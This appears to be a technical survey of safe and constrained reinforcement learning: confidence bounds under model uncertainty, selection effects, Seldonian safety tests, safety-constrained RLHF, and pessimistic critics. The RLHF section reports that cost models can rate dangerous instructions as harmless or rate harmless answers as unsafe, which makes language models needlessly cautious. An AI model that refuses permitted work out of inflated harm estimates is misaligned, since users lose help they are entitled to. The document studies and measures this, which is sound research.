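Uncertainty about the model undermines the usual proof of strong duality. In a single model, reward minus λ times cost is a return, with reward r − λc at each step. Wang and colleagues explain that this no longer holds when reward and cost have different worst models, because the combination is then not the worst-case return of any single reward function. They suspected that strong duality might fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues,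 2025) later gave an example in which it does.

The example has two states, which we can picture as a workroom and a charging station. A robot earns 1 point of reward for each step in the workroom and 1 point of charge for each step at the station. In the workroom, it can stay or try to move to the station, which succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. It always returns from the station to the workroom. A success probability of 0.75 is the worst case for reward, because the robot leaves the workroom more often, while 0.25 is the worst case for charging.

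In Ma and colleagues' numerical example of the gap, no policy can meet the charging requirement, but their formulas also give a gap when the robot can meet it. Suppose the episode continues after each step with probability 0.5 and the robot needs an expected charge of at least 0.1. The table shows three policies, with a weight of 2.45 on charging.

| Policy in the workroom | Worst-case reward | Worst-case charge | Weighted score |
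|---|---|---|---|
| Never try to leave | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |
| Try to leave 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.973 |
| Always try to leave | 1.455 | 0.222 | 2.000 |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the requirement, but the other two score higher. Changing the weight does not help, because it raises the score of one extreme policy or the other. The best value of the penalised problem is 1.755, compared with 1.727 for the original. If the engineers knew the probability of success, the gap would disappear.

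Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their penalty method still ends with a policy that meets the limit in every plausible model. However, the method may give up reward. In the charging example, a method that settled on always trying to leave would meet the requirement but earn about 16% less than the best policy.

Ma and colleagues propose a method that needs no penalty weight. If the policy violates a limit in the worst case, the method improves the return that the limit applies to. Otherwise, it improves the reward. It keeps a record of the best policy that has met all the limits within a small tolerance. They prove that the method gets close to the best policy, but the remaining error grows with the size of the set of plausible models, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful with a wide set like the one from Hoeffding's inequality. An earlier version of the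 paper left out this error, and they corrected this during peer review.

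## Keeping the bounds valid when choosing among many policies

The bounds so far hold only if the policy was not chosen because its estimates looked good. But a learning algorithm compares many policies and keeps the one whose estimates look best. This selection can invalidate a bound far more than the correlation between reward and cost errors does.

### Twenty policies just over the limit

Suppose the engineers have 20 candidate policies for the delivery robot, each with a true cost return just above the limit of 6. They estimate each cost with a standard error of 1 and pass a policy if its 95% upper bound is at most 6. Any one of these policies wrongly passes 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

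1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

By comparison, if the engineers need two 95% bounds to hold at once and ignore ρ, the joint coverage is still at least 90%.

Estimates from the same logs or the same model tend to err together, so the engineers have fewer separate chances to be wrong. If the cost errors of every pair of policies had a correlation of 0.8, the chance of at least one wrong pass would fall to about 19%, still nearly four times the intended 5%. The example is an extreme case because none of the candidates is safe. But policies close to the limit are common in practice, since reward often rises with cost and an algorithm that maximises reward will then favour policies near the limit.

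### Lucky errors in both estimates

Engineers usually want high reward and low cost, so they tend to pick a policy whose reward they have overestimated and whose cost they have underestimated. How far this goes depends on ρ. Suppose all 20 policies have the same true reward and cost returns, each estimate has a standard error of 1, and errors for different policies are independent. The engineers pick the policy with the highest estimated reward minus cost. The largest of 20 standard normal errors averages 1.87, and the chosen policy's reward is too high, and its cost too low, by an average of

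1.87 × √((1 − ρ)/2).

| ρ | Average error in each estimate | How often the chosen policy's 95% cost bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.77 | 43% |
| 0 | 1.32 | 66% |
| +0.8 | 0.59 | 86% |

A negative ρ makes the problem worse because overestimated reward tends to come with underestimated cost, while with a positive ρ the errors partly cancel in the score. If the engineers had picked a policy at random, its cost bound would have held 95% of the time whatever ρ was. Knowing ρ helps them predict how much selection weakens the bound, but they still need a method that accounts for it.

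### What the candidates add to the multiplier

Wachi and colleagues, who fitted separate GPs to reward and cost, allow for selection by making their intervals wide enough for every candidate in every round. Wachi and colleagues multiply each standard deviation by

√(2 ln(|Z| j² π² / (6Δ))),

where |Z| is the number of candidate pairs of targets, j is the round, Δ is the allowed failure probability and π is the circle constant. The formula follows from dividing up Δ. A normal error exceeds c standard deviations, in one direction or the other, with probability at most e^(−c²/2). Each candidate in round j gets a share of 6Δ/(π² j² |Z|), and setting the two expressions equal gives the multiplier. The shares for all candidates and rounds add up to Δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The method can therefore run for any number of rounds.

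| Candidates | Round | Δ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 2.64 |
| 100 | 1 | 5% | 4.02 |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 5.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5% | 5.18 |

Going from one candidate to 100 adds 1.38 to the multiplier, and going from the first round to the tenth adds another 1.02. Halving Δ, so that the reward and cost intervals can share the original 5%, adds only 0.14.

The larger multipliers also require much more data. Suppose a policy's estimated cost is 4 and the cost of single shifts has a standard deviation of 5. To bring the upper bound down to 6, the engineers would need to average 17 shifts with the ordinary multiplier of 1.645, 159 with 5.04 and 168 with 5.18.

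Some of this width is unnecessary because the formula relies on a simple inequality and guards against errors in both directions. An exact one-sided calculation with the same shares would give 4.52 instead of 5.04. But even the wide intervals depend on the GP modeling the returns well. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always feasible and that a few unsafe deployments may occur.

### A fresh safety test

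The simplest remedy is to choose a policy with one set of data and test it with another. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), built a general framework around this idea. They call its algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour and a failure probability, and the algorithm then works as follows:

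1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The engineers can compare a million policies in the second step without weakening the guarantee, because the errors that made the candidate look good on the first part of the data are independent of its errors on the second part. If they also require a minimum reward, they can use the second part to test both returns at the full 5% level each, by the intersection-union argument.

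Thomas and colleagues tried this on a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes, in which a policy calculates how much insulin a person should inject before a meal. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm used the same data to estimate the performance of every policy and returned the one with the best estimate. Its reward penalised low blood sugar, but it still often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

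The guarantee covers one attempt. If a policy fails and the engineers try others on the same held-out data, they are using those data for selection too. Collecting fresh data for each attempt does not fully solve this, because 20 attempts with policies just over the limit would again let at least one through 64% of the time. The engineers can instead keep the total failure probability from ever exceeding 5% by giving attempt j a failure probability of 6 × 5%/(π² j²), which comes to 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34% for the first three attempts.

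### Bounds for every candidate at once

Engineers who cannot collect or set aside more data can compute upper bounds that hold for all the candidates at once. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni multiplier is 2.81. They can then choose any policy whose bound is within the limit, for any reason, even after seeing all the estimates. If they also want a reward bound for each candidate, they need 40 bounds and a multiplier of 3.02. As with the GP intervals, most of the increase comes from the number of candidates rather than from bounding reward as well as safety.

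This approach can need much more data than a fresh test. If the engineers have recorded 25 shifts for each of the 20 policies, they would need about 960 more shifts to make the simultaneous bounds as narrow as an ordinary 95% bound on 25 shifts. A fresh test of the chosen policy would need only 25 more.

When engineers have already dropped some candidates as unsafe, they may want to correct only for the rest. *Many-to-one comparisons after safety selection in multi-arm clinical trials* (Hlavin, Hampson and Koenig, 2017) examines whether this is valid in trials where researchers drop the treatments with worrying toxicity data, then test whether any of the others works better than a control. If one of three treatments drops out, correcting for two comparisons instead of three lowers the required test statistic from 2.35 to 2.21.

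Hlavin and colleagues prove that dropping unsafe-looking treatments from the correction for efficacy tests is valid if a patient's toxicity and efficacy measurements have a correlation of zero or more. If the correlation is negative, treatments that look safe by luck also tend to look effective by luck, and false claims of efficacy become too common, especially at −1. For a robot whose engineers average reward and cost over the same shifts, this correlation is ρ, so they could drop unsafe-looking policies from the correction for their reward tests only if ρ is not negative. The benefit is small, and the result does not guarantee that the remaining candidates are safe. *Designing multi‐arm multi‐stage clinical trials* (Jaki and Hampson, 2015) includes a minimum safety requirement in the design and also considers safety in the final test.

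### Testing in a fixed order

The engineers need assurance only that they will not pass an unsafe candidate, which is a weaker requirement than a valid bound for every candidate. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to choosing settings for a trained model, such as the threshold above which an image classifier reports an object. For each setting, they test the hypothesis that its error rate is too high, and they control the probability of passing even one bad setting. The user can then pick freely among the settings that pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried bounds that hold for all settings at once, but these performed poorly because finding them is a harder problem than necessary.

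Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for the number of candidates. The engineers put the candidates in order before looking at the test data, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first one that fails. For example, if the robot's policies differ only in their speed limit, the engineers might start with the slowest.

| Speed limit (m/s) | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | 95% upper bound on cost | Bonferroni upper bound |
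|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 3.74 | 4.43 |
| 1.0 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 4.54 | 5.23 |
| 1.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5.64 | 6.33 |
| 2.0 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 6.84 | 7.53 |
| 2.5 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 8.54 | 9.23 |

The first three policies pass, the fourth fails, and the engineers choose the third, with an estimated reward of 10. With Bonferroni, only the first two would pass, and the best estimated reward would be 7.6. The fixed sequence is valid because an unsafe policy can pass only if the earliest unsafe one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the engineers collect the shifts for each speed only when they reach it, they also never have to run the robot at 2.5 metres per second.

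A bad order loses this advantage. If the engineers started with the fastest policy, it would fail and no policy would pass. A reward requirement also makes the order harder to choose. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle several requirements by computing a p-value for each and using the largest, which is the intersection-union rule in another form. For the robot, the p-value for cost is the chance that a policy exactly at the cost limit would produce a cost estimate at least as low as the one observed. If the reward return must be at least 8, the slowest policy fails on reward and the fastest fails on cost. The engineers should start with the policy at 1.5 metres per second, whose p-values are both 2.3%, but they can't use the test data to find that out.

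### Ordering candidates on a reward-cost frontier

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, learn the order from a separate part of the data. For the robot, their procedure would be:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, estimate the reward and cost of every candidate. Keep only the Pareto frontier, which contains the policies that no other candidate beats on both estimates.
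3. Still on the first part, compute each remaining policy's largest p-value and put the policies in order from lowest to highest.
4. On the second part, test the policies in this order at the full 5% and stop at the first failure.
5. Choose the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that passed.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used this method to speed up a language model by skipping some of its computation. They chose among 6,480 combinations of settings and wanted to limit the loss of accuracy with 90% confidence. A Bonferroni correction would have allowed each combination an error rate of only 0.0015%. Across five text classification tasks, Pareto testing needed the least computation of the methods with a guarantee. It did better than ordering all the combinations by p-value alone, which ignores differences in computation between combinations with similar accuracy. Two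 methods that did not correct for selection exceeded the limit on accuracy loss more often than the permitted 10%, even though one of them required each combination to pass a valid significance test.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) also uses Pareto testing, and warns that a good order is hard to find when there are many settings without a clear structure. Comparing many policies is also difficult for robots because a robot's policy affects what it encounters. Researchers can try thousands of settings on the same text, which the settings do not change, but engineers need new shifts for each candidate robot policy, or a reliable way to estimate the policy's returns from old logs.

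### A safety test for a language model

Language models are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers with high predicted rewards. In a variant called Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harm separately. The developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, then maximise the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. The language model is the policy, and each answer is a one-step episode.

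Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian safety test to this method. They train the language model on one set of prompts under a deliberately strict limit,

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the cost limit. They make K larger than a single bound would require, because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data. They then score the final model's answers to held-out prompts and return the model only if the upper bound on its average cost is at most τ. The theorem limits the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds τ. It makes no promise about reward, so ρ does not matter.

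GPT-4 compared the answers of a three-billion-parameter model trained this way with those of a Safe RLHF model on 100 test prompts. It rated the first model's answers less harmful in 46% of comparisons and more harmful in 29%. It rated them more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%, so the extra caution in training did not reduce helpfulness in this comparison.

Chittepu and colleagues also ran the whole procedure 30 times with a permitted failure rate of 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the runs are independent, this gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, which narrowly supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show how well the test rejects unsafe ones. The result also depends on the learned cost model, which was used to classify language models as safe or unsafe.

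### If the harm model is wrong

The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, not the harm that people would suffer or even the harm that human judges would see. Suppose the developers score answers to 4,000 held-out prompts and find an average cost of −0.50 with a standard deviation of 2, against a limit of 0. The 95% upper bound is −0.45, so the language model passes. If the cost model underrates the harm in these answers by an average of 0.6, their true average cost is about 0.10, above the limit. Scoring more prompts would reduce the sampling error but would not correct the cost model's error.

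Scoring a model on held-out prompts removes the advantage it gains from lucky prompts, but not from mistakes in the scoring. Training pushes the language model towards answers with high reward scores and low cost scores, which can include harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. The same cost model then scores the held-out answers and repeats its mistakes. An answer that gives dangerous instructions in bland language might score as both helpful and harmless, just as a robot policy might score as safe because its model has missed the glass partition.

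*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports such mistakes in the original Safe RLHF cost model. The cost model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, and 0.70 to a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues attribute these scores to sensitivity to keywords. Overrating harm in this way makes a language model needlessly cautious. The same sensitivity can also let through a harmful answer that avoids the usual words, which creates false confidence in the model's safety.

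They also trace errors to the use of comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they still have to mark one as more harmful. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's score over the limit.

The cost model of Chittepu and colleagues learns only from comparisons, which determine the differences between scores but not the scores themselves. Adding 3 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. Safe RLHF uses additional training terms to push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. Pandit and colleagues instead train their cost model directly on labels of safe and unsafe. It agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time, which is better, but a safety test based on its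 scores would still miss the remaining errors.

Developers can avoid relying on the cost model in the final test by asking people to judge a random sample of the finished model's answers. If the judges find no harmful answers among 300, the 95% upper bound on the share they would consider harmful is 1%. The bound is valid only if the developers did not use the sample to choose the model, and a sample of this size would probably miss harms much rarer than 1%.

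Even with a correct cost model, the guarantee from Chittepu and colleagues assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which fails if attackers look for new ways to elicit harmful answers. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so a model can meet it while giving a few very harmful answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Its method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and was about as helpful. However, its constraint adds up the improvements across the distribution without subtracting any deterioration, so a model could satisfy it by greatly lowering typical costs even if its most harmful answers got worse. The method also relies on a learned cost model.

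*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates an answer. This makes it easy to try many balances, but each is another candidate policy. Developers who pick the balance that looks best would need a fresh safety test or a procedure such as fixed-sequence testing, as they would when choosing among separately trained models.

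## What pessimism has cost trained agents

Agents that learn under a cost limit often either do so little that they earn almost no reward or far exceed the limit. Separate bounds could contribute to either failure, but only by a limited amount. For the delivery robot, a Bonferroni correction raises the cost bound from 5.64 to 5.96, about 0.3 standard errors, and knowing ρ could recover no more than that. The effect on a combined score can be larger, about 2.2 points for the robot at ρ = +0.8 and λ = 1. Trained agents have lost far more than this, mostly for other reasons.

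### Timid and reckless agents on the same tasks

Wachi and colleagues compared seven methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task. Every method learned a policy from fixed recordings, with a cost limit of 20 per episode. In the table, a reward of 0 matches the worst recorded episode and 1 matches the best, while a cost of 1 equals the limit.

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Highest cost on any task |
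|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP tuning | Adjusts the policy's targets after trial episodes | 9 of 9 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| CPQ | Treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 8 of 9 | 0.00 | 3.06 |
| CDT | Gives the policy a target cost equal to the limit | 7 of 9 | 0.72 | 2.23 |
| CCAC | Learns how actions relate to different limits | 4 of 9 | 0.56 | 7.62 |
| COptiDICE | Estimates which actions the best safe policy would take | 4 of 9 | 0.45 | 6.60 |
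| BEAR-Lag | Adds an adjustable penalty for cost | 3 of 9 | 0.38 | 12.35 |
| BCQ-Lag | Adds an adjustable penalty for cost | 1 of 9 | 0.78 | 27.00 |

CPQ usually stayed within the cost limit by earning very little reward. On Ant-Run, where a four-legged robot has to run, it earned a reward of 0.01 at zero cost. GP tuning earned 0.78 on the same task while using 77% of the limit, so staying within the limit did not require giving up nearly all the reward. On Ant-Velocity, CPQ earned a reward of −1.01, well below that of the worst recorded episode.

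BCQ-Lag failed in the opposite direction, with a cost on HalfCheetah 27 times the limit. A missing correction for joint coverage cannot plausibly explain this, because the correction adds only about 0.3 standard errors to a bound. The standard error would have to be more than 80 times the limit for the correction to account for the excess. Wachi and colleagues attribute both kinds of failure largely to the difficulty of predicting a new policy's performance from another policy's recordings.

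The comparison between CDT and GP tuning is the most informative because both use the same kind of policy with the same network settings. CDT sets the policy's targets to the highest recorded reward and the cost limit, while GP tuning tries different targets and measures the policy's returns. These measurements corrected CDT's excess caution on Hopper and its unsafe behavior on Ant-Circle. On Hopper, CDT used only 12% of the cost limit and earned a reward of 0.68, while GP tuning found targets that used 42% of the limit and earned 0.83. On Ant-Circle, CDT's cost was 2.23 times the limit. GP tuning reduced it to 0.77 times the limit, while the reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41.

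GP tuning did this with independent GPs for reward and cost, which is good evidence that separate bounds can suffice. It also met a doubled limit of 40 on all nine tasks. But it had an advantage over the other methods because it could run 20 trial episodes for each pair of targets it tried. It also started from targets the researchers assumed were safe, with target costs between 0 and 5.

No run included a correlated model, so the experiment doesn't show that one would have been useless, but such a model had limited room to help. On five of the nine tasks, GP tuning already used between 77% and 90% of the limit, so tighter bounds of any kind could have let it use at most the remaining 10% to 23%. On HalfCheetah it used only 15%, but its reward of 0.99 was already close to the best in the recordings.

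### Critics that exaggerate cost

Many agents learn with a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost of an action. If the critic underestimates the cost of a dangerous action, the policy may learn to take it. A conservative safety critic guards against this with an extra training term that raises its cost predictions.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that pessimism often inflates or flattens a critic's cost predictions. Suppose three actions have true costs of 1, 3 and 6. A critic that predicts 3, 5 and 8 overestimates every cost by 2, but the policy can still learn which action is safest and by how much. If the predictions are 7, 7.5 and 8, the differences nearly disappear, so the policy gets little guidance towards safer actions and the agent can lose reward without becoming safer.

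Their alternative concentrates the pessimism where the critic is uncertain:

1. For each recorded action, compute an uncertainty score, u, from how much that action could change the critic's parameters.
2. Give the action a weight of log(1 + u), and double the weight if its predicted cost is above average.
3. Multiply the term that raises the predicted costs by this weight.
4. For the most uncertain actions, estimate a cost from similar actions that the critic predicts confidently, and move the critic's prediction towards it.

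For a critic with one parameter, the score is g²/(Σg_i² + δ), where g is how strongly the prediction for this action depends on the parameter, g_i is the same quantity for each action in the training batch, and δ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose g and every g_i are 1, and δ is also 1 to keep the numbers simple. An action with nine similar examples in the batch then has a score of 0.1, and an action with no similar examples has a score of 1. The unfamiliar action therefore gets about 7 times the weight of the familiar one, or 15 times if its predicted cost is also above average.

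The table shows the average reward and cost per episode. The middle version uses the first three steps but not the fourth, which Bethell and colleagues call refinement.

| Task (χ) | Conservative critic | Targeted pessimism, no refinement | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | Reward 6.56, cost 1.03 | Reward 6.56, cost 1.06 | Reward 6.55, cost 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | Reward 8.65, cost 5.28 | Reward 8.84, cost 5.44 | Reward 8.84, cost 5.05 |
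| CarButton1 (5) | Reward 5.48, cost 5.57 | Reward 6.31, cost 6.37 | Reward 6.38, cost 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | Reward 6.45, cost 6.49 | Reward 7.49, cost 8.02 | Reward 7.69, cost 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | Reward −1.53, cost 3.91 | Reward 0.55, cost 3.34 | Reward 3.92, cost 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | Reward 4.13, cost 2.71 | Reward 6.64, cost 0.62 | Reward 3.76, cost 0.20 |

On CarButton2, the full method earned about 19% more reward than the conservative critic at a similar cost. Most of the extra reward came from targeting the pessimism, but that change alone raised the cost from 6.49 to 8.02. Refinement then lowered the cost to 6.32. The agent therefore needed better cost estimates as well as targeted pessimism. On HalfCheetah, refinement cut the cost by about two thirds but also eliminated much of the reward.

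The critics' maps of predicted cost on CarGoal2 support the explanation about flattened differences. The squared error between each map's slope and the true slope was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 0.10 for the new one. The conservative critic separated safe areas from unsafe ones slightly better than the others, but it was the least accurate about how cost changes from place to place, which is what the policy learns from.

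The headline 40% reduction in safety violations matches the comparison on the CarButton tasks with an agent that has no safety critic. But the full method had a higher cost on CarButton1 than the conservative critic, 6.01 compared with 5.57. The results also varied widely. On CarButton2, the conservative critic's reward was 6.45 ± 2.44 and the full method's was 7.69 ± 0.62.

The paper lists a value χ beside each task without defining it, but it is probably the cost limit. If so, the full method's average cost exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks and the conservative critic's on five, so both agents were too dangerous on most tasks, even though the conservative critic was also losing reward on some of them. More pessimism would not necessarily have fixed this, because a flatter critic gives the policy less information about how to be safe.

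The full method changes both where pessimism is applied and how accurate the cost estimates are. It trains separate reward and cost critics and never uses the correlation ρ between their errors, so its gain on CarButton2 does not show that ignoring ρ made the conservative critic too cautious.

### Pairing optimism with pessimism

Pessimism can also keep an agent from collecting the data that would make it less pessimistic. If the robot avoids the east corridor because its cost there is uncertain, that cost stays uncertain. Researchers who want an agent to respect the limit while it learns therefore often combine pessimism about cost with optimism about reward, as Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues did in *DOPE* (2022). Their agent starts with a baseline policy whose cost return is known and below the limit:

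1. Follow the baseline policy until the data are good enough to plan with.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities, and keep every model that is consistent with the data.
3. Add a penalty to the estimated cost of each action. The penalty is larger for actions that the agent has rarely tried in the same state.
4. Add a bonus to the estimated reward of the same actions.
5. Choose a policy and a plausible model together, so that the raised reward is as high as possible and the raised cost stays within the limit.
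6. Follow this policy for an episode and return to step 2.

The part of the penalty that covers transition errors also determines the bonus. If this part adds ε to a policy's cost return, the matching bonus adds

H/(d − C_b) × ε

to its reward return, where H is the number of steps in an episode, d is the cost limit and C_b is the baseline's cost return.

An example shows where this ratio comes from. Suppose a shift has 20 steps, each step brings at most one point of reward and one of cost, the cost limit is 6, and the baseline has a cost return of 2. The best safe policy has a cost return of exactly 6, but uncertainty adds a penalty of 1, so its estimated cost return is 7. The agent can still use it on 80% of shifts and follow the baseline on the rest, because 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6, ignoring the penalty on the baseline. Each baseline shift loses at most 20 points of reward, so the average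 loss is at most 4. The bonus is 20/4 = 5 points on 80% of shifts, which also averages 4. The mixture therefore looks at least as good as always using the best safe policy, and the agent has a reason to keep exploring it.

The bonus steers the agent towards actions whose uncertainty is lowering its reward, and the new data then reduce the penalty, but the bonus doesn't recover the reward already lost.

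DOPE's bonus and penalty depend on the same uncertainty, but DOPE does not model ρ. The two versions of the two-state building have the same transition data, so DOPE would add the same bonus and penalty in both, even though ρ has opposite signs.

Combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost also assumes values that may be implausible together. With the delivery robot's original estimates, it means acting at the 95% level as if R were 11.64 and C were 5.64. That pair lies inside the robot's 95% ellipse at ρ = +0.8 but far outside it at ρ = −0.8. When ρ is negative, a policy that earns more reward than estimated will probably also cause less harm than estimated. An agent that used the correlation might explore differently, but it would still need the same upper bound on cost to respect a firm limit.

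### The price of never exceeding the limit

Regret measures the total reward an agent gives up while learning, compared with following the best safe policy from the start. The table shows proven upper bounds on regret over K episodes with S states and A actions, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Bound on regret | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²S√(AK) | Total can grow as fast as the regret bound |
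| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(d − C_b) | None, with high probability |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/(d − C_b) | None, with high probability |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S√(AK)/(d − C_b) | None, with high probability |

OptCMDP is optimistic about both reward and cost, so it can exceed the cost limit while it learns. DOPE's bound is larger than OptCMDP's by a factor of H/(d − C_b), the same ratio as in the bonus. That factor is 5 for the 20-step robot, and would be 20 if the baseline's cost return were 5 instead of 2. These are upper bounds, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

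The time spent on the baseline policy also depends strongly on the gap d − C_b. For DOPE, the number of initial baseline episodes grows as S²AH⁴/(d − C_b)², so halving the gap quadruples that number. One test problem had three states, two actions, six steps per episode, a limit of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6. The formula gives about 4,000 baseline episodes, even before including constants and logarithmic factors.

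Bura and colleagues ran each method 20 times on their test problems. On one of them, a simulated media streaming system, OptCMDP learned fastest but repeatedly exceeded the limit. OptPess-LP, an earlier method with a reward bonus and a cost penalty, never exceeded the limit but kept returning to its baseline policy for long periods. DOPE also respected the limit and switched to better policies much sooner. Bura and colleagues attribute this to DOPE's second source of optimism, which is that it can plan with the most favourable plausible model. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP models the covariance between reward and cost errors, so the improvement came from a better balance between optimism and pessimism.

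Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reduced the penalty further with DOPE+, a method from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*. The effect of a transition error depends on the values of the possible next states. DOPE assumes that each value could be as high as H. But the errors in the probabilities out of a state must add up to zero, so only the differences between these values matter. Suppose a clear corridor leads to a future cost of 2 and a crowded one to a future cost of 3. Moving 0.1 of probability from clear to crowded raises the expected cost by 0.1. With H = 20, an argument like DOPE's allows for an increase of 20 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 4.

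DOPE+ uses the variance of the next state's value instead of its maximum. The expected variances along an episode add up to no more than the variance of the total cost, which is at most H². Bounding each of the H steps separately would give H³, because a single step can have a variance of up to H². Yu and colleagues prove a bound of 2H² for the quantity they need. The penalty grows with the square root of the variance, so DOPE+ saves a factor of √H. When the baseline leaves a gap proportional to H, the new regret bound is within a factor of about √S of the best any algorithm could achieve.

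Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a three-state problem with 30 steps per episode, over 200,000 episodes and five runs. Neither exceeded the limit, and DOPE+ had lower regret. The difference in regret is close to a direct measurement of needless caution, because the two methods differ mainly in the size of their bonuses and penalties, and the smaller penalty was still large enough. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of dependence between reward and cost errors, because Yu and colleagues assume independent noise in reward and cost, and their bound on transition errors takes absolute values, which removes the signs that determine ρ.

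The penalty used in the safety proof remains far too large for practical use. In the 2024 version of the paper, one term in Yu and colleagues' formula would still add more than 400 to every action's estimated cost after 200,000 visits, although an action's true cost is at most 1. No policy would appear safe, so the agent would follow its baseline throughout the experiment. The tested version presumably used smaller constants, in which case the safety proof does not apply to it. Smaller constants would also have preserved much more reward than any adjustment for ρ could.

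### Falling back on a safe policy

An agent can be less cautious at the start of an episode if it can switch to a safe policy later. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a cautious policy that engineers have trained in a simulator or on old recordings. Before each step, the agent adds together:

- the cost so far in the episode
- the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy
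- a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics.

If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 6, has already run up a cost of 2.5, and expects a further cost of 2. With a penalty of 1, the total is 5.5 and the robot goes ahead. With a penalty of 2, the total is 6.5 and it falls back. (The actual method also gives later costs less weight.)

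The agent learns its new policy in simulated episodes that end wherever the cautious policy would take over. It then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid situations that trigger the cautious policy if it can earn more elsewhere. Without these early endings, the agent kept triggering the cautious policy and had higher costs in two of the simulated tasks.

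SOOPER also adds a reward bonus for actions with uncertain results. Under its assumptions, it respects the cost limit in every learning episode with high probability, and its regret is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where N is the number of episodes and Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

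In five simulated tasks with five runs each, the researchers trained the cautious policy under one set of dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under another. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. None of the three other methods both stayed within the limit and clearly beat SOOPER on the same task. They also ran SOOPER five times on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car stayed within the limit throughout training and, by the end, earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy.

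Pessimism may not account for the whole difference on the race car, because the cautious policy came from an imperfect simulator, which may also have hurt its performance. An experiment on swinging up a pole better isolates the effect of pessimism by varying the weight of the uncertainty penalty. Higher weights made the agent respect the limit more consistently and reduced its reward only slightly.

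Another test varied the size of the reward bonus. Regret was lowest with an intermediate bonus, because the agent explored too little with a small one and spent too many episodes exploring with a large one. In a third test, SOOPER reached near-optimal performance from each of three starting policies that differed in how cautious they were. This suggests that an agent can overcome excessive initial caution if it can safely collect more data.

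Like DOPE, SOOPER derives its bonus and its penalty from the same uncertainty about the dynamics. It measures this uncertainty using only the size of the disagreement among several networks. The networks also predict reward and cost, so engineers could estimate ρ from their paired returns. The experiments vary how much weight the agent gives to uncertainty but never use those pairs.

### When the agent needs optimism about cost

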